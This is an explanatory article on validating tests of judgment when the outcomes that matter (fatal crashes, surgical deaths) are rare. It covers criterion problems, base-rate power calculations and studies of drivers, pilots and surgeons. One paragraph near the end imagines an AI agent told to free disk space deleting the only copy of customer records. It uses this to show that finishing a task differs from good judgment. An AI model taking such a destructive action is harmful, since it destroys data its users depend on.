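# Validating judgment assessments when the outcomes that matter are rare

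## What it means to validate a test of judgment

A test of judgment assesses how well someone notices a danger, weighs it and decides what to do about it. Licensing authorities, airlines and hospitals use such tests to help decide whom to trust with a car, an aircraft or a patient. Validating a test means gathering evidence on whether its scores justify that decision. The natural check is to see who later causes a fatal crash or an avoidable death, but these events are so rare for any one driver or surgeon that this seldom works. Most validation work in these fields therefore consists of finding something else to check the scores against.

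British learner drivers take a test of this kind before they can book a driving test. According to the government's page *Hazard perception test*, the learner watches 14 video clips of everyday road scenes and earns points for spotting each "developing hazard" as soon as it starts to happen. A developing hazard is something that would cause a driver to act, for instance by changing speed or direction. A car parked at the roadside doesn't count until the learner gets closer and the car's right-hand indicator starts to flash. One clip contains two hazards. The pass mark is 44 points out of 75, according to the companion page *Pass mark and test result*.

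Suppose one learner scores 43 on the hazard perception test and another scores 44. The learner with 43 must book the whole theory test again. To find out whether the pass mark, or the test itself, separates more dangerous drivers from safer ones, a researcher could follow both sorts of learner onto the road and count their crashes. Crashes would then be the criterion, the outcome that a test should predict and against which the validator checks it. This is difficult because the base rate, the share of people, cases or trials in which the outcome occurs, is low. If one in every thousand new drivers had a serious crash each year (an invented figure), a researcher who followed 2,000 of them for a year would expect two crashes. Even if both happened to drivers from the lower-scoring half, that would mean very little, since chance alone would produce that result one time in four. Researchers have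 compared hazard perception scores with crash records, but they needed many thousands of drivers.

Without such numbers, the validator uses a proxy, which is any measure that replaces the one that matters. An instructor's rating is a proxy for safe driving. A surrogate outcome is a type of proxy in which a more common or earlier event stands in for the rare outcome, as complications after surgery may stand in for deaths.

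Validity is how well evidence supports the use people make of a test score. The usual names for the kinds of evidence go back to a committee of the American Psychological Association. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained and extended the committee's scheme. Predictive evidence comes from comparing scores with a later criterion, such as crashes in the years after the test. Concurrent evidence comes from comparing scores with a criterion measured at about the same time, such as an examiner's marks on a drive that same week. Content evidence shows that the test items are a fair sample of the situations that matter, for example that the clips cover junctions, children and rain in sensible proportion. Construct evidence bears on whether the score reflects the quality the tester has in mind, here the ability to perceive hazards, when no single outcome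 defines that quality.

### The criterion problem

Early testers judged validity almost entirely by the criterion, the outcome a test was meant to estimate. By the 1920s, according to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, they described a test as valid for anything it could estimate accurately. This rule works if the outcome is worth estimating, but personnel psychologists soon found that it often wasn't. The difficulty of finding a measurable outcome that captures what the assessor cares about became known as the criterion problem.

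The standard framing of the problem comes from the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who in 1949 defined the "ultimate criterion" as "the complete final goal of a particular type ..." (quoted in the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace*, 1991). For a driving test, that might be a lifetime of driving without needless harm to anyone. Nobody can score that, so every criterion in actual use is an approximation. It may leave out part of what matters (criterion deficiency) or include something that doesn't (criterion contamination). Military training grades, the National Research Council's example, have both faults. Because they rest largely on written tests, they can omit the handling of equipment and can depend more on verbal ability than the job does.

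Contamination is most misleading when the same irrelevant factor also affects the test under study. If recruits take a written selection test and the criterion is a written exam, good readers do well on both, which raises the correlation and makes the selection test look better than it is. A hands-on test of the work might look worse by comparison.

A. J. Snow encountered most of these problems in the 1920s, when choosing tests for applicants to drive taxicabs for the Yellow Cab Company in Chicago. According to *Testing Taxi-Drivers*, a newspaper report of the day, Snow worked as a driver for a time and invented a "fear test." The tests were meant to reduce accidents, so the company's accident record was the obvious criterion. *Procedures in employment psychology* (Bingham and Freyd, 1926) reproduces Snow's account of what was wrong with it.

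Snow sorted accidents into eight types. Five were caused by recklessness, carelessness about the state of the car, panic, slow or variable reactions, and lack of foresight. Drivers who lacked foresight handled the car well but failed to judge situations such as small children playing beside an empty street. Snow left the other three types (illness, domestic worry and unavoidable accidents) to the company's medical, welfare and maintenance staff. Bingham and Freyd concluded that an investigator needs as many criteria as there are types of accident, because a test that identifies drivers who panic won't necessarily identify drivers who lack foresight.

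Luck also affected the accident records, so two drivers equally at fault could have different results. In Snow's own illustration, given in *Procedures in employment psychology*, one driver hits a rotten telegraph pole, which breaks, and nobody is hurt. Another makes the same mistake but hits a sound pole and injures a passenger. New drivers had more accidents while they learned the job, and ice or a careless pedestrian could cause anyone to have an accident. Snow's remedy was to use the opinion of the company's legal department, which marked each accident as gross negligence, unavoidable or questionable. This removed some of the luck and was probably the best available option. But it replaced a count of events with the judgment of lawyers, who had the passengers' and witnesses' reports and may well have judged the driver who injured a passenger more harshly.

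The company began using the tests in January 1925. A chart in *Procedures in employment psychology* shows that accidents per mile were substantially lower over the first four months of that year than over the same months of 1923 and 1924, but it does not give the figures. Bingham and Freyd credited the tests. Yet elsewhere in the book they criticize German laboratories for judging tests by the improvement of a whole department, because something other than the tests might explain it. The same doubt applies to the Chicago chart, which has no comparison group. Snow's accident record was a troublesome criterion even though accidents were common enough that Snow could write of drivers with two in two months. Fatal crashes have all the faults of that record and a low base rate as well.

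A much larger case comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force checked its battery of pilot selection tests by sending 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores. According to the National Research Council, every man in the lowest of nine score bands failed to complete training, compared with 23.9 percent of those in the highest. This is about as strong as predictive evidence gets in personnel testing. However, the criterion was completing training, and the Air Force wanted pilots who were good in combat. Navy psychologists under Captain John Jenkins therefore asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly have fly beside them and two they would not. None of the tests devised to predict success in training predicted these nominations to any marked degree.

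That finding deserves some caution because the combat pilots had all passed training, and correlations shrink when the weakest candidates are missing from a sample. Comrades may also have nominated pilots partly for being good company. The tests may therefore have been more closely related to combat performance than the correlations indicate. Still, the study shows that strong evidence for a test's validity on one criterion isn't enough to establish its validity on another, even when the second follows the first in the same career. Jenkins made this point in the title of a 1946 article, "Validity for What?"

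*The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) reviews 75 years of research on criteria, starting in 1917, and describes a shift away from "brute prediction" toward asking what a criterion means and whether it has itself been validated. It also stresses that different parties hold competing values about what good performance is. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology still treats the matter as open. Its *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) notes that selecting on a given test may improve results in one area of an organization and harm them in another. This problem is especially likely when selecting for judgment. For example, a hospital that selected its surgeons for caution might see fewer deaths during surgery but more deaths among patients whom no surgeon was willing to operate on.

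### Validating without an adequate criterion

Cronbach and Meehl's paper is the classic answer to what a validator should do when every available criterion is faulty. They proposed testing a theory rather than looking for one decisive comparison. The validator states a theory of the quality, or construct, that the test is supposed to measure, works out what else should be true if the theory is right, and checks those predictions. Cronbach and Meehl called the resulting web of predictions a nomological network, meaning a set of linked laws, at least some of which involve observable things.

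"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a hypothetical test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition, so the investigator collects more facts. The test correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, and it has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims. We would expect this pattern if the test measured anxiety, but not if it measured ambition. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the positive ones because they rule out ambition as the explanation.

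The same paper gives a real example with a rare and deadly outcome. One scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire, was built from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with "psychopathic personality". A survey of hunting accidents in Minnesota later found that hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters. Cronbach and Meehl took this as slight support for the scale. They thought it would be nonsense to redefine the scale as a measure of accident proneness, because professional actors also scored high, as did high school students whose classmates thought them irresponsible. Clinicians familiar with the scale would have predicted all of these results. The shootings were too rare to validate the scale on their own, but they could add to the evidence from more common observations.

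Construct evidence can also be quantified, within limits. The square of the correlation between two measures is the share of variation they have in common. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in its scores (.40 × .40) does not reflect creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a relevant laboratory task, a tentative lower bound for the share that does reflect creativity is 36 percent, which puts that share between 36 and 84 percent. One could do the same for a hazard perception test, with plain reaction speed in place of arithmetic knowledge.

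A weakness of this approach is that a determined test developer can explain away any failed prediction. When a predicted correlation doesn't appear, the fault may lie in the test, the other measure or the theory, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. To guard against this, Cronbach and Meehl insisted that the steps of inference be explicit and public, and that a claim be given up after repeated negative results. The approach also falls short when outcomes are rare, because a network of more common observations can make it credible that a test measures hazard perception without showing how many deaths a given pass mark would prevent, or whether it would prevent any.

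Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, later made this reasoning more practical by treating validation as an argument for a stated use of a score. For the hazard perception test, the argument has roughly four steps: the learner's responses yield a fair score; the score would be much the same with different clips; performance on the clips carries over to the road; and refusing a license to people who score below 44 does more good than harm. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, recommends concentrating on the most questionable assumptions. For this test, the most questionable is surely that performance on the clips carries over to the road. More evidence that the scoring is consistent would be easy to gather but would not support that assumption.

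On this view, it makes no sense to call a test valid without saying for what use. The same score might justify steering a learner toward extra lessons but not keeping that learner from driving. The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the professional rulebook in the United States from AERA, APA and NCME, likewise calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this conflates what a score means with whether a particular use of it is justified. The distinction is fair. In licensing, however, the use depends on a claim about meaning, that low scorers are more likely to hurt someone, so a validator can't defend the use without examining that claim.

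### Judgment, skill and completing the task

Snow's example of a driver who "can drive all right" but doesn't foresee the child stepping into the street shows why judgment should be kept apart from technical skill. Skill is how well someone carries out an action once they have chosen it. Judgment here means noticing a danger, weighing it, and stopping or changing course when warranted. A surgeon with excellent technique may still continue an operation that should be stopped.

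Tests of skill are easier to build, and for a long time companies used them to select drivers. *The Accident-Prone Automobile Driver*, a study in the American Journal of Psychiatry, reported no evidence in the literature that tests of reaction time and coordination could tell high-accident drivers from low-accident ones, and suggested that they measured something closer to driving skill. But in *The prediction of accidents of taxicab drivers*, Ghiselli and Brown (1949) gave paper-and-pencil tests to 67 drivers and found that speed at tapping and dotting correlated .47 and .35 with accidents, though only over the first five weeks of employment. Dexterity may matter most while a driver is still learning the job, which would fit Snow's remark about early accidents, but it is hard to be sure with only 67 drivers.

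Completing a task is also different from showing good judgment. A pilot who lands in weather that called for diverting has completed the task, perhaps with great skill, but has shown poor judgment. Most such landings end well, which is part of why crashes are rare and why a clean record is weak evidence of good judgment. A pilot who diverts does not reach the destination, so an assessor who scores only arrivals will rank these two pilots in the wrong order.

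The same question now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks rather than only answering questions. In an agent evaluation, testers give the system a job in a controlled environment, such as a mock-up of a company's servers, let it work, and then examine what it did. Many evaluations score only whether the agent finished the job. An evaluation of judgment adds a hazard to the job. Suppose the agent is asked to free up disk space, and the largest folder holds the only copy of some customer records. Deleting the folder without a faulty command would complete the task and show skill, but good judgment would be to leave the folder alone and ask. If the agent does ask, the testers are in the same position as the examiner whose learner has just passed the hazard perception test. They have a good score from an artificial setting, but the criterion they care about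 is severe harm in real use, and they may have few or no cases of it to check the score against.

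## Calculating whether the real outcome can be used

Before looking for a substitute, a validator should check whether the real outcome can be used. The calculation requires the outcome's base rate, the number of people or trials available, and the size of the difference that would matter. It takes a few minutes and can prevent a long study that could not have detected that difference.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

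Suppose a surgeon has performed an operation 100 times and no patient has died. The surgeon's true death rate could still be well above zero. If that rate is p, each patient survives with probability 1 − p, and if the operations are independent, all n patients survive with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a record this good would occur only 5 percent of the time:

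(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 100 operations without a death, the 95 percent upper bound is about 3 percent.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) recommended it to surgeons, crediting a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. Eypasch thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on one such series.

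If no events occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n, so bringing it down to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials. A single event raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The trials must also be independent. Thirty thousand trips by the same ten drivers are evidence mostly about those ten drivers.

The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. A new operation with no deaths in 30 cases has a bound of 10 percent, and an established one with no deaths in 3,000 has a bound of 0.1 percent, but this doesn't show that the new one is a hundred times as dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. If two independent safeguards have each worked 300 times without failing, each has a bound of 1 percent. But if both really failed 1 percent of the time, both would have perfect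 records only about once in 400 times, so the product of the two bounds is far more pessimistic than a 95 percent bound should be.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from what people already know, on the grounds that "it is better to be candid than conservative." Suppose experience with other surgeons is treated as equivalent to observing about 3 deaths in 1,000 operations. Adding this surgeon's 100 operations without a death gives 3 in 1,100, or 0.27 percent, far below the 3 percent bound. That is probably a better figure for planning, but it assumes that this surgeon resembles the others, which may be what the validator is trying to find out.

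### How many events a comparison needs

A study that compares crashes or deaths between low and high scorers needs enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent.

Take two groups of equal size, such as the lower-scoring and higher-scoring halves of a year's learner drivers, and let d be the total number of crashes in both. If the crashes divide roughly evenly, the standard error of the logarithm of the rate ratio is √(2/d + 2/d), or 2/√d. The true log ratio has to be 2.80 standard errors from zero. Of this, 1.96 is the conventional threshold for significance at the 5 percent level, and the other 0.84 ensures that the estimate passes the threshold four times in five. Setting ln(rate ratio) equal to 2.80 × 2/√d and solving for d gives:

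d = 4 × 2.80² / (ln rate ratio)² ≈ 31.4 / (ln rate ratio)²

Dividing d by the base rate gives the number of people to follow for a year. The two base rates below are illustrative averages across both groups.

| Rate ratio between the groups | Events needed | People, if 5% have the event each year | People, if 1 in 10,000 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | about 630 | 12,600 | 6.3 million |
| 2 | about 65 | 1,300 | 650,000 |

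The number of events needed depends on the size of the difference and hardly at all on how rare the outcome is. A rarer outcome only means that more people must be followed to collect those events. A validator should therefore first calculate how many events to expect, because even a sample of 100,000 drivers will yield only ten deaths.

The table's event counts are also too low unless the groups are equal in size. If the validator compares those who fail with those who pass, and only 10 percent fail, the 4 in the formula becomes 1/(0.1 × 0.9), or 11.1. Detecting a ratio of 1.25 then takes about 1,750 events.

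### Why rare outcomes shrink correlations

Many validation studies report a correlation between test scores and the outcome. When the outcome is a rare yes-or-no event, the correlation will be small even if the test is good, and readers often mistake the small correlation for a failure of the test.

To see why, imagine that every driver has a liability to crash in a given year. This is a continuous quantity that combines everything pushing the driver toward a crash, including bad luck, and the driver crashes if it exceeds some threshold. Suppose liability follows a normal curve and correlates 0.5 with test scores, which would be a strong relationship. The researcher can't see liability, only whether each driver crashed. *Artificial Dichotomization*, a chapter of an online statistics guide, gives the factor by which this loss of detail shrinks the correlation:

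factor = φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the base rate, z is the threshold with that share of the normal curve above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that threshold. If 3 percent of drivers crash, z is 1.88, the height is 0.068 and the factor is 0.40, so the true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.20. If 0.1 percent crash, the factor is 0.107 and the correlation appears as about 0.05. Even at a base rate of 50 percent, the best case, it appears as 0.40.

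On the same assumptions, the lower-scoring half of drivers would have about 9 times as many crashes as the higher-scoring half at the 3 percent base rate, and about 36 times as many at the 0.1 percent base rate, even though the score explains only a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in the outcome (0.05 squared). Both can be true because almost nobody crashes in either half. The score hardly improves a prediction about any one driver, since "no crash" is nearly always right, but it identifies the group in which most crashes will happen.

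A true correlation of 0.5 is a high estimate for an outcome that depends as much on luck as a crash does. At the 0.1 percent base rate, if the true correlation were about 0.13, the lower-scoring half would have twice as many crashes as the higher-scoring half, but the observed coefficient would be about 0.01. Many licensing authorities would want to know about a test that could identify a group with twice as many crashes.

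McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When effect sizes disagree*, warned that the choice of statistic can change a study's conclusions because a correlation depends on how common the event is. According to their table on the CBU statistics Wiki, when half the people have the event, a "medium" correlation requires the average scores of people with and without the event to differ by 0.50 standard deviations. When 1 percent have the event, the same correlation requires a difference of 2.51 standard deviations, which is larger than almost any test of judgment could produce.

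It is better to report the event rate in each band of scores, as the Army Air Force did with its pilot applicants. Allred, in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, illustrates this with invented data in which test and performance correlate only .19. In the top score band 67 percent of people succeed, compared with 41 percent in the bottom band. Allred considers this test inefficient, which it would be for picking individual employees, but a difference that size would matter a great deal if failure meant a death.

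A correlation can shrink further when the weakest candidates are missing from the data, a problem that also made the Navy's study of combat pilots hard to interpret. In another of Allred's invented data sets, the correlation is .52 for everyone, .39 without those who scored below 10 out of 50, and .28 without those who scored below 20. The problem especially affects licensing tests, because people who fail and never retake the test don't drive, so they have no crashes to count.

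A small coefficient is not evidence in a test's favor, because a useless test also produces a coefficient near zero. Distinguishing a useful test with a small coefficient from a useless one requires enough events.

### What surgeons' death rates can show

In June 2013 the National Health Service in England first published death rates for individual surgeons. In *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) estimated how likely these figures were to identify a surgeon whose patients died too often. They used national death rates and caseloads for six kinds of operation from 2010 to 2014. The death rates ranged from 0.07 percent for bariatric (weight-loss) surgery to 4.5 percent within 90 days of surgery for cancer of the esophagus or stomach. For each operation, they calculated the probability that a surgeon with two to five times the usual death rate would exceed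 the upper control limit, a level an average surgeon should exceed by chance only 2.5 percent of the time.

| Operation | Usual death rate | Average cases per surgeon | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer resection | 3.0% in 90 days | 55 | About 20% at triple the usual rate |
| Esophagus or stomach cancer resection | 2.4% in 30 days | 23 | Under 20% at four times the usual rate |
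| Hip replacement | 0.4% in 90 days | 48 | Under 20% at five times the usual rate |
| Thyroid removal | 0.08% in hospital | 69 | Under 20% at five times the usual rate |
| Bariatric surgery | 0.07% in hospital | 75 | Under 20% at five times the usual rate |

For colon surgery, detecting a tripled death rate with 90 percent power would take over 200 operations per surgeon, but the median surgeon had done 55 in three years. For thyroid and bariatric surgery, Harrison and colleagues thought a surgeon was unlikely to do enough operations in a career to give a good chance of detecting even five times the usual rate.

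The 20 percent power figure for colon surgery depends on a strict limit of seven deaths in 55 operations, which a surgeon with the usual 3 percent death rate would reach only about once in 800 times. A limit of five deaths would still satisfy the 2.5 percent rule, since the same surgeon would reach it 2.4 percent of the time. A surgeon with a 9 percent death rate would reach it 56 percent of the time. The published figure may therefore be too low for an authority willing to investigate more surgeons whose true death rate is normal. Even with the limit of five, though, nearly half of surgeons with triple the usual death rate would go undetected, as would about three-quarters of those with double.

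Strict limits are common because a false alarm can end a career. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* calculated that, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a pancreatic surgeon doing 50 operations a year would be flagged only if their death rate were more than five times the average.

For operations where death is rarest, no limit on the number of deaths works well. An ordinary thyroid surgeon with 69 cases has about a 5 percent chance of one death, so the limit can't be one. If the limit is two, a surgeon with five times the usual death rate has about a 3 percent chance of reaching it. That surgeon has a 76 percent chance of no deaths in 69 operations, and an ordinary surgeon's chance, at 95 percent, is only 1.25 times as high. The same sort of ratio determines how much an AI evaluation with no failures can show.

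### Why "within the expected range" is weak reassurance

When the NHS published the 2013 figures, an official said that death rates for almost all surgeons were within the expected range, as Digital Health's *Last surgical speciality data published* reported. Across the six operations that Harrison and colleagues studied, the published results were acceptable for all but one of more than 3,000 surgeons. A 2.5 percent false-alarm rate would have flagged about 80 of them by chance, so the limits used must have been much wider.

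Walker, Neuburger and colleagues (2013) warned in *Public reporting of surgeon outcomes* that such reporting could produce "false complacency." They defined poor performance as double the national death rate and compared the number of operations needed to detect it with the number surgeons actually did, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Low statistical power leads to false reassurance when examining surgical outcomes*. Heart surgeons did around 100 a year, but bowel cancer surgeons typically did about 10. The median caseload would have to be ten times higher to identify even six in ten poorly performing bowel surgeons, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013). Walker and colleagues advised against treating a lack of evidence of poor performance as evidence of acceptable performance.

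A death rate within the expected range is evidence that a surgeon's performance is acceptable, but hardly enough to act on. Suppose that 5 in every 100 colon surgeons have triple the usual death rate (an invented share) and that the chance of detecting each is 20 percent. On average, one of the five is detected and the other four remain within the expected range, along with about 95 ordinary surgeons. A patient who picks a surgeon from within that range therefore reduces the risk of getting one with triple the usual death rate only from 5 percent to about 4 percent.

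*Outcome Data*, from the Society for Cardiothoracic Surgery, tells patients there is "no reason for any concern" if a surgeon's or hospital's survival rate is within expectations. This reassurance is closest to defensible in heart surgery, because about three-quarters of heart surgeons do enough operations over three years for the figures to identify poor performance. The same reassurance would be wrong for the remaining quarter and for most bowel surgeons.

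### Pooling years and pooling surgeons

Pooling more years of data only partly solves the problem. By the London School's figures, 17 percent of bowel cancer surgeons and 9 percent of esophageal and stomach surgeons did enough operations in three years. With five years of data, the share rose to about a third. But a surgeon's skill and practice can change over that time, as Healio (2013) noted in its report on the study, so the pooled rate may not reflect the surgeon's current performance. Waiting longer also exposes more patients to an unsafe surgeon. A surgeon who does 55 colon operations every three years takes 11 years to reach 200. If the surgeon's death rate is triple the usual one, 18 patients will have died by then instead of six.

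Reviewing the figures after every operation, which Harrison and colleagues favor, would catch some problems sooner. It would also cause more false alarms, because each test is another chance to fail by bad luck, as *Half of all doctors are below average* points out. With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, an ordinary surgeon has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one.

Both research groups also recommended judging hospitals instead of surgeons when numbers are low, but for some operations, most hospitals also perform too few. Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004) calculated how many operations a US hospital would have to perform for a doubled death rate to be detectable, and how many hospitals performed that many in three years. For heart bypass surgery, the minimum was 219, which 90 percent of hospitals performing the operation reached. For craniotomy (opening the skull), it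 was 64, and only 33 percent reached it. For hip replacement, it was 2,668, and fewer than 1 percent reached it.

The minimums for craniotomy and hip replacement differ by a factor of about 40, but multiplying each by its national death rate gives almost the same number of expected deaths, seven for craniotomy and eight for hip replacement. As before, power depends on the number of events. Both numbers are far below 65 mainly because the comparison is with a national rate, which has almost no sampling error.

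The problem is even worse in small specialties. *Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery* examined Dutch hospitals, which must do at least 20 pancreatic operations a year. The benchmark death rate for removing the head of the pancreas was 2.7 percent. A hospital that did the minimum number of operations for two years could be identified as an outlier only if its death rate reached 14.2 percent.

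Pooling surgeons' results can make a dangerous surgeon harder to find. If one of five equally busy surgeons has triple the usual death rate and the other four are ordinary, the hospital's rate is only 1.4 times the usual one. By the two-group formula, detecting a ratio of 3 takes about 26 deaths, while detecting a ratio of 1.4 takes about 280, which is more than ten times as many, and the hospital has only five times the surgeon's caseload. Judging hospitals makes sense when the suspected fault lies in something the surgeons share, such as nursing or intensive care, but it is a poor way to assess one person's judgment.

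Even a record of no deaths is not reliable evidence that a hospital is safer than others. *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery* (Dimick and Welch, 2008) identified US hospitals where no Medicare patient had died after a given operation from 1997 to 1999, and compared their death rates in 2000 with those of other hospitals. The rates did not differ significantly for four of five operations, although the heart bypass result was uncertain enough to allow for a real advantage. For pancreatic cancer surgery, the hospitals with no earlier deaths had a higher death rate, 11.2 percent compared with 8.7 percent elsewhere. These hospitals had done fewer operations, according to MDedge's *Hospitals With Zero Mortality For a Procedure Had Fewer Cases*. A hospital with few cases is more likely to have no deaths by luck, and for many operations a low caseload also goes with worse results.

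Walker's and Harrison's groups both preferred measuring outcomes more frequent than death, such as complications or readmissions. Ratings of surgical skill are another possible measure. England's National Consultant Information Programme, a restricted portal where surgeons can review their own results, now includes length of stay and readmissions alongside deaths, according to Getting It Right First Time's *NCIP data now refreshed up to September 2025*.

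Still, validating a test of surgeons' judgment is easier than judging a particular surgeon, because the validator can compare hundreds of low scorers with hundreds of high scorers. If each of the 742 colon surgeons in Harrison's data had done the median of 55 operations, they would have done about 40,000 in total, with roughly 1,200 deaths. If they had all taken the test, that would be nearly twice the 630 deaths needed to detect a rate ratio of 1.25. The real requirement would be higher, since deaths among one surgeon's patients aren't independent and the surgeons with the best judgment may get the sickest patients, but the study would be worth attempting. The same calculation gives about 10 deaths for the 175 thyroid surgeons. Detecting even a doubled death rate takes 65, so a validator would need more than six times as much data as the whole country had produced.

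## Following enough people for the real outcome to occur

Checking a test against crashes or deaths requires hundreds or thousands of events, so the test usually has to be one that a whole state or profession takes. Learner drivers and newly trained doctors take such tests, and in a few places researchers have compared the scores with drivers' later crashes or doctors' patient outcomes. Higher scores were mostly associated with better outcomes. However, the driving studies generally got enough events by counting crashes of almost any severity, so they are weak evidence about whether the tests predict fatal ones.

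### Crashes among new drivers

*The development of hazard perception testing* (Grayson and Sexton, 2002) describes Britain's first attempt, in which the National Foundation for Educational Research built four hazard perception tests. The tests gave highly consistent scores, and three distinguished experienced drivers from inexperienced ones, but several later studies found no association between the scores and drivers' accidents. TRL, a transport research laboratory, then selected the items that required scanning the road and anticipating trouble. Scores on those items appeared to have some association with past accidents, and TRL developed similar new clips. Hazard perception became part of the British theory test at the end of 2002.

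The main British follow-up is the Department for Transport's *Cohort II*, which Wells and colleagues published in 2008. It began with 42,851 learners and ran for six years, during which the new test came in. Researchers surveyed those who passed the practical test, and got responses from over 10,000 drivers at six months and just under 2,000 at three years. The crash data therefore come only from drivers who kept answering, and omit any crash that killed the driver who would have reported it.

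Wells and colleagues found a link between how quickly new drivers responded to hazards in the test and their later accidents, but whether requiring the test reduced accidents is a separate question. The review article *Hazard Perception in Driving* reports an estimate that adding the test to UK licensing reduced crashes on public roads, excluding low-speed ones, by 11.3 percent in the year after the test. By the formula for two equal groups, detecting a difference that small takes about 2,200 crashes. If one driver in 10,000 had a fatal crash each year, the same comparison for fatal crashes would take about 22 million drivers.

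An 11.3 percent reduction would support the policy, but it isn't evidence that low scorers crash more. Grayson and Sexton explain that the main aim was to get learners to train, rather than simply to keep poor scorers off the road, and in TRL's trial three hours of training raised learners' scores to roughly those of experienced drivers. A test that gets learners to train could prevent crashes even if its scores didn't predict who would crash. Comparing drivers before and after a change in the law also has the same weakness as the Chicago taxi chart, since other things may have changed too. The Department for Transport itself warns that the associations in *Cohort II* are not necessarily causal.

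The DRIVE study in New South Wales followed 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24 who held a first-year provisional license, and linked their questionnaire answers to their test attempts and police-reported crashes. Drivers who had failed the hazard perception test at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed the first time (95 percent interval 1.27 to 2.63), after adjustment for social background, behavior and how they had learned to drive. Failing the practical driving test at least four times was associated with a similar increase in risk, 1.79 times (1.20 to 2.65).

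The DRIVE intervals are wide for such a large cohort because few drivers fail repeatedly. When one group is much smaller than the other, the width depends almost entirely on the number of events in the smaller group, and an interval of 1.27 to 2.63 is about what 30 crashes in that group would give. Among rural drivers, those who failed the hazard perception test at least twice had 5.53 times the risk, but the interval runs from 1.63 to 18.71, so that result may depend on as few as three crashes.

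Queensland introduced its hazard perception test in 2008. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, compared drivers who failed it with drivers who passed, controlling for age, sex and how much they drove. Those who failed were 25 percent more likely to have an "active" crash in the following year, with an interval of 6 to 48 percent. An active crash happens while the driver's vehicle is moving, except when parking or reversing, and can include anything from a dented bumper to a death. The interval implies at least about 550 crashes, of which probably only a small fraction were serious.

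The pass mark in this study came from a ROC curve, which shows, for every possible pass mark, what share of the drivers who crashed would fail and what share of the other drivers would fail. If the researchers drew the curve from the same crashes that produced the 25 percent, that figure probably makes the test look a little better than it is, because a pass mark that suits one set of crashes usually does less well on the next. Horswill and colleagues also found that failing drivers were 17 percent more likely (6 to 29 percent) to have had active crashes between getting their provisional license and taking the test. This supports the main result, since nothing the state did to drivers who failed could have caused crashes that had already happened.

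*VicRoads hazard perception test*, a study in Victoria, came closer to the outcome that matters by using police-reported crashes in which someone was hurt. The test's scores helped to identify new drivers who had fatal or serious-injury crashes, even though the test was short and gave inconsistent results, which would normally weaken any real relationship. For crashes with less serious injuries, the link appeared only among 18-year-old women, whereas in New South Wales the hazard perception result was particularly strong among men. I would expect chance to produce disagreements like this when researchers divide a modest number of crashes into subgroups.

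### Deaths among hospital patients

Hospital doctors are easier to study than drivers because many of their patients are old and very ill, and deaths are common. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) followed 6,898 hospitalists (doctors who specialize in treating inpatients) who had finished training between 2016 and 2018. The outcomes came from 455,120 hospitalizations from 2017 to 2019 of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65. Their median age was 79.

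The predictor was each doctor's score on the first certification exam of the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). Gray and colleagues compared the top and bottom quarters of scorers, adjusting for patients' characteristics, doctors' years of experience and the calendar year. They also used hospital fixed effects, so they were comparing doctors within the same hospital. Otherwise, the whole difference could have come from well-run hospitals hiring more high scorers.

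| Outcome | Overall figure | Top exam quarter compared with bottom (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 3.5% | 8.0% lower (3.1% to 13.0%) |
| Readmission within 7 days | 5.6% | 9.3% lower (5.7% to 13.0%) |
| Death within 30 days | 8.8% | 3.5% lower (0.4% to 6.7%) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 16.6% | No association |
| Specialist consultations | 1.01 per stay | 2.4% more (0.8% to 3.9%) |
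| Length of stay | 3.6 days | No association |

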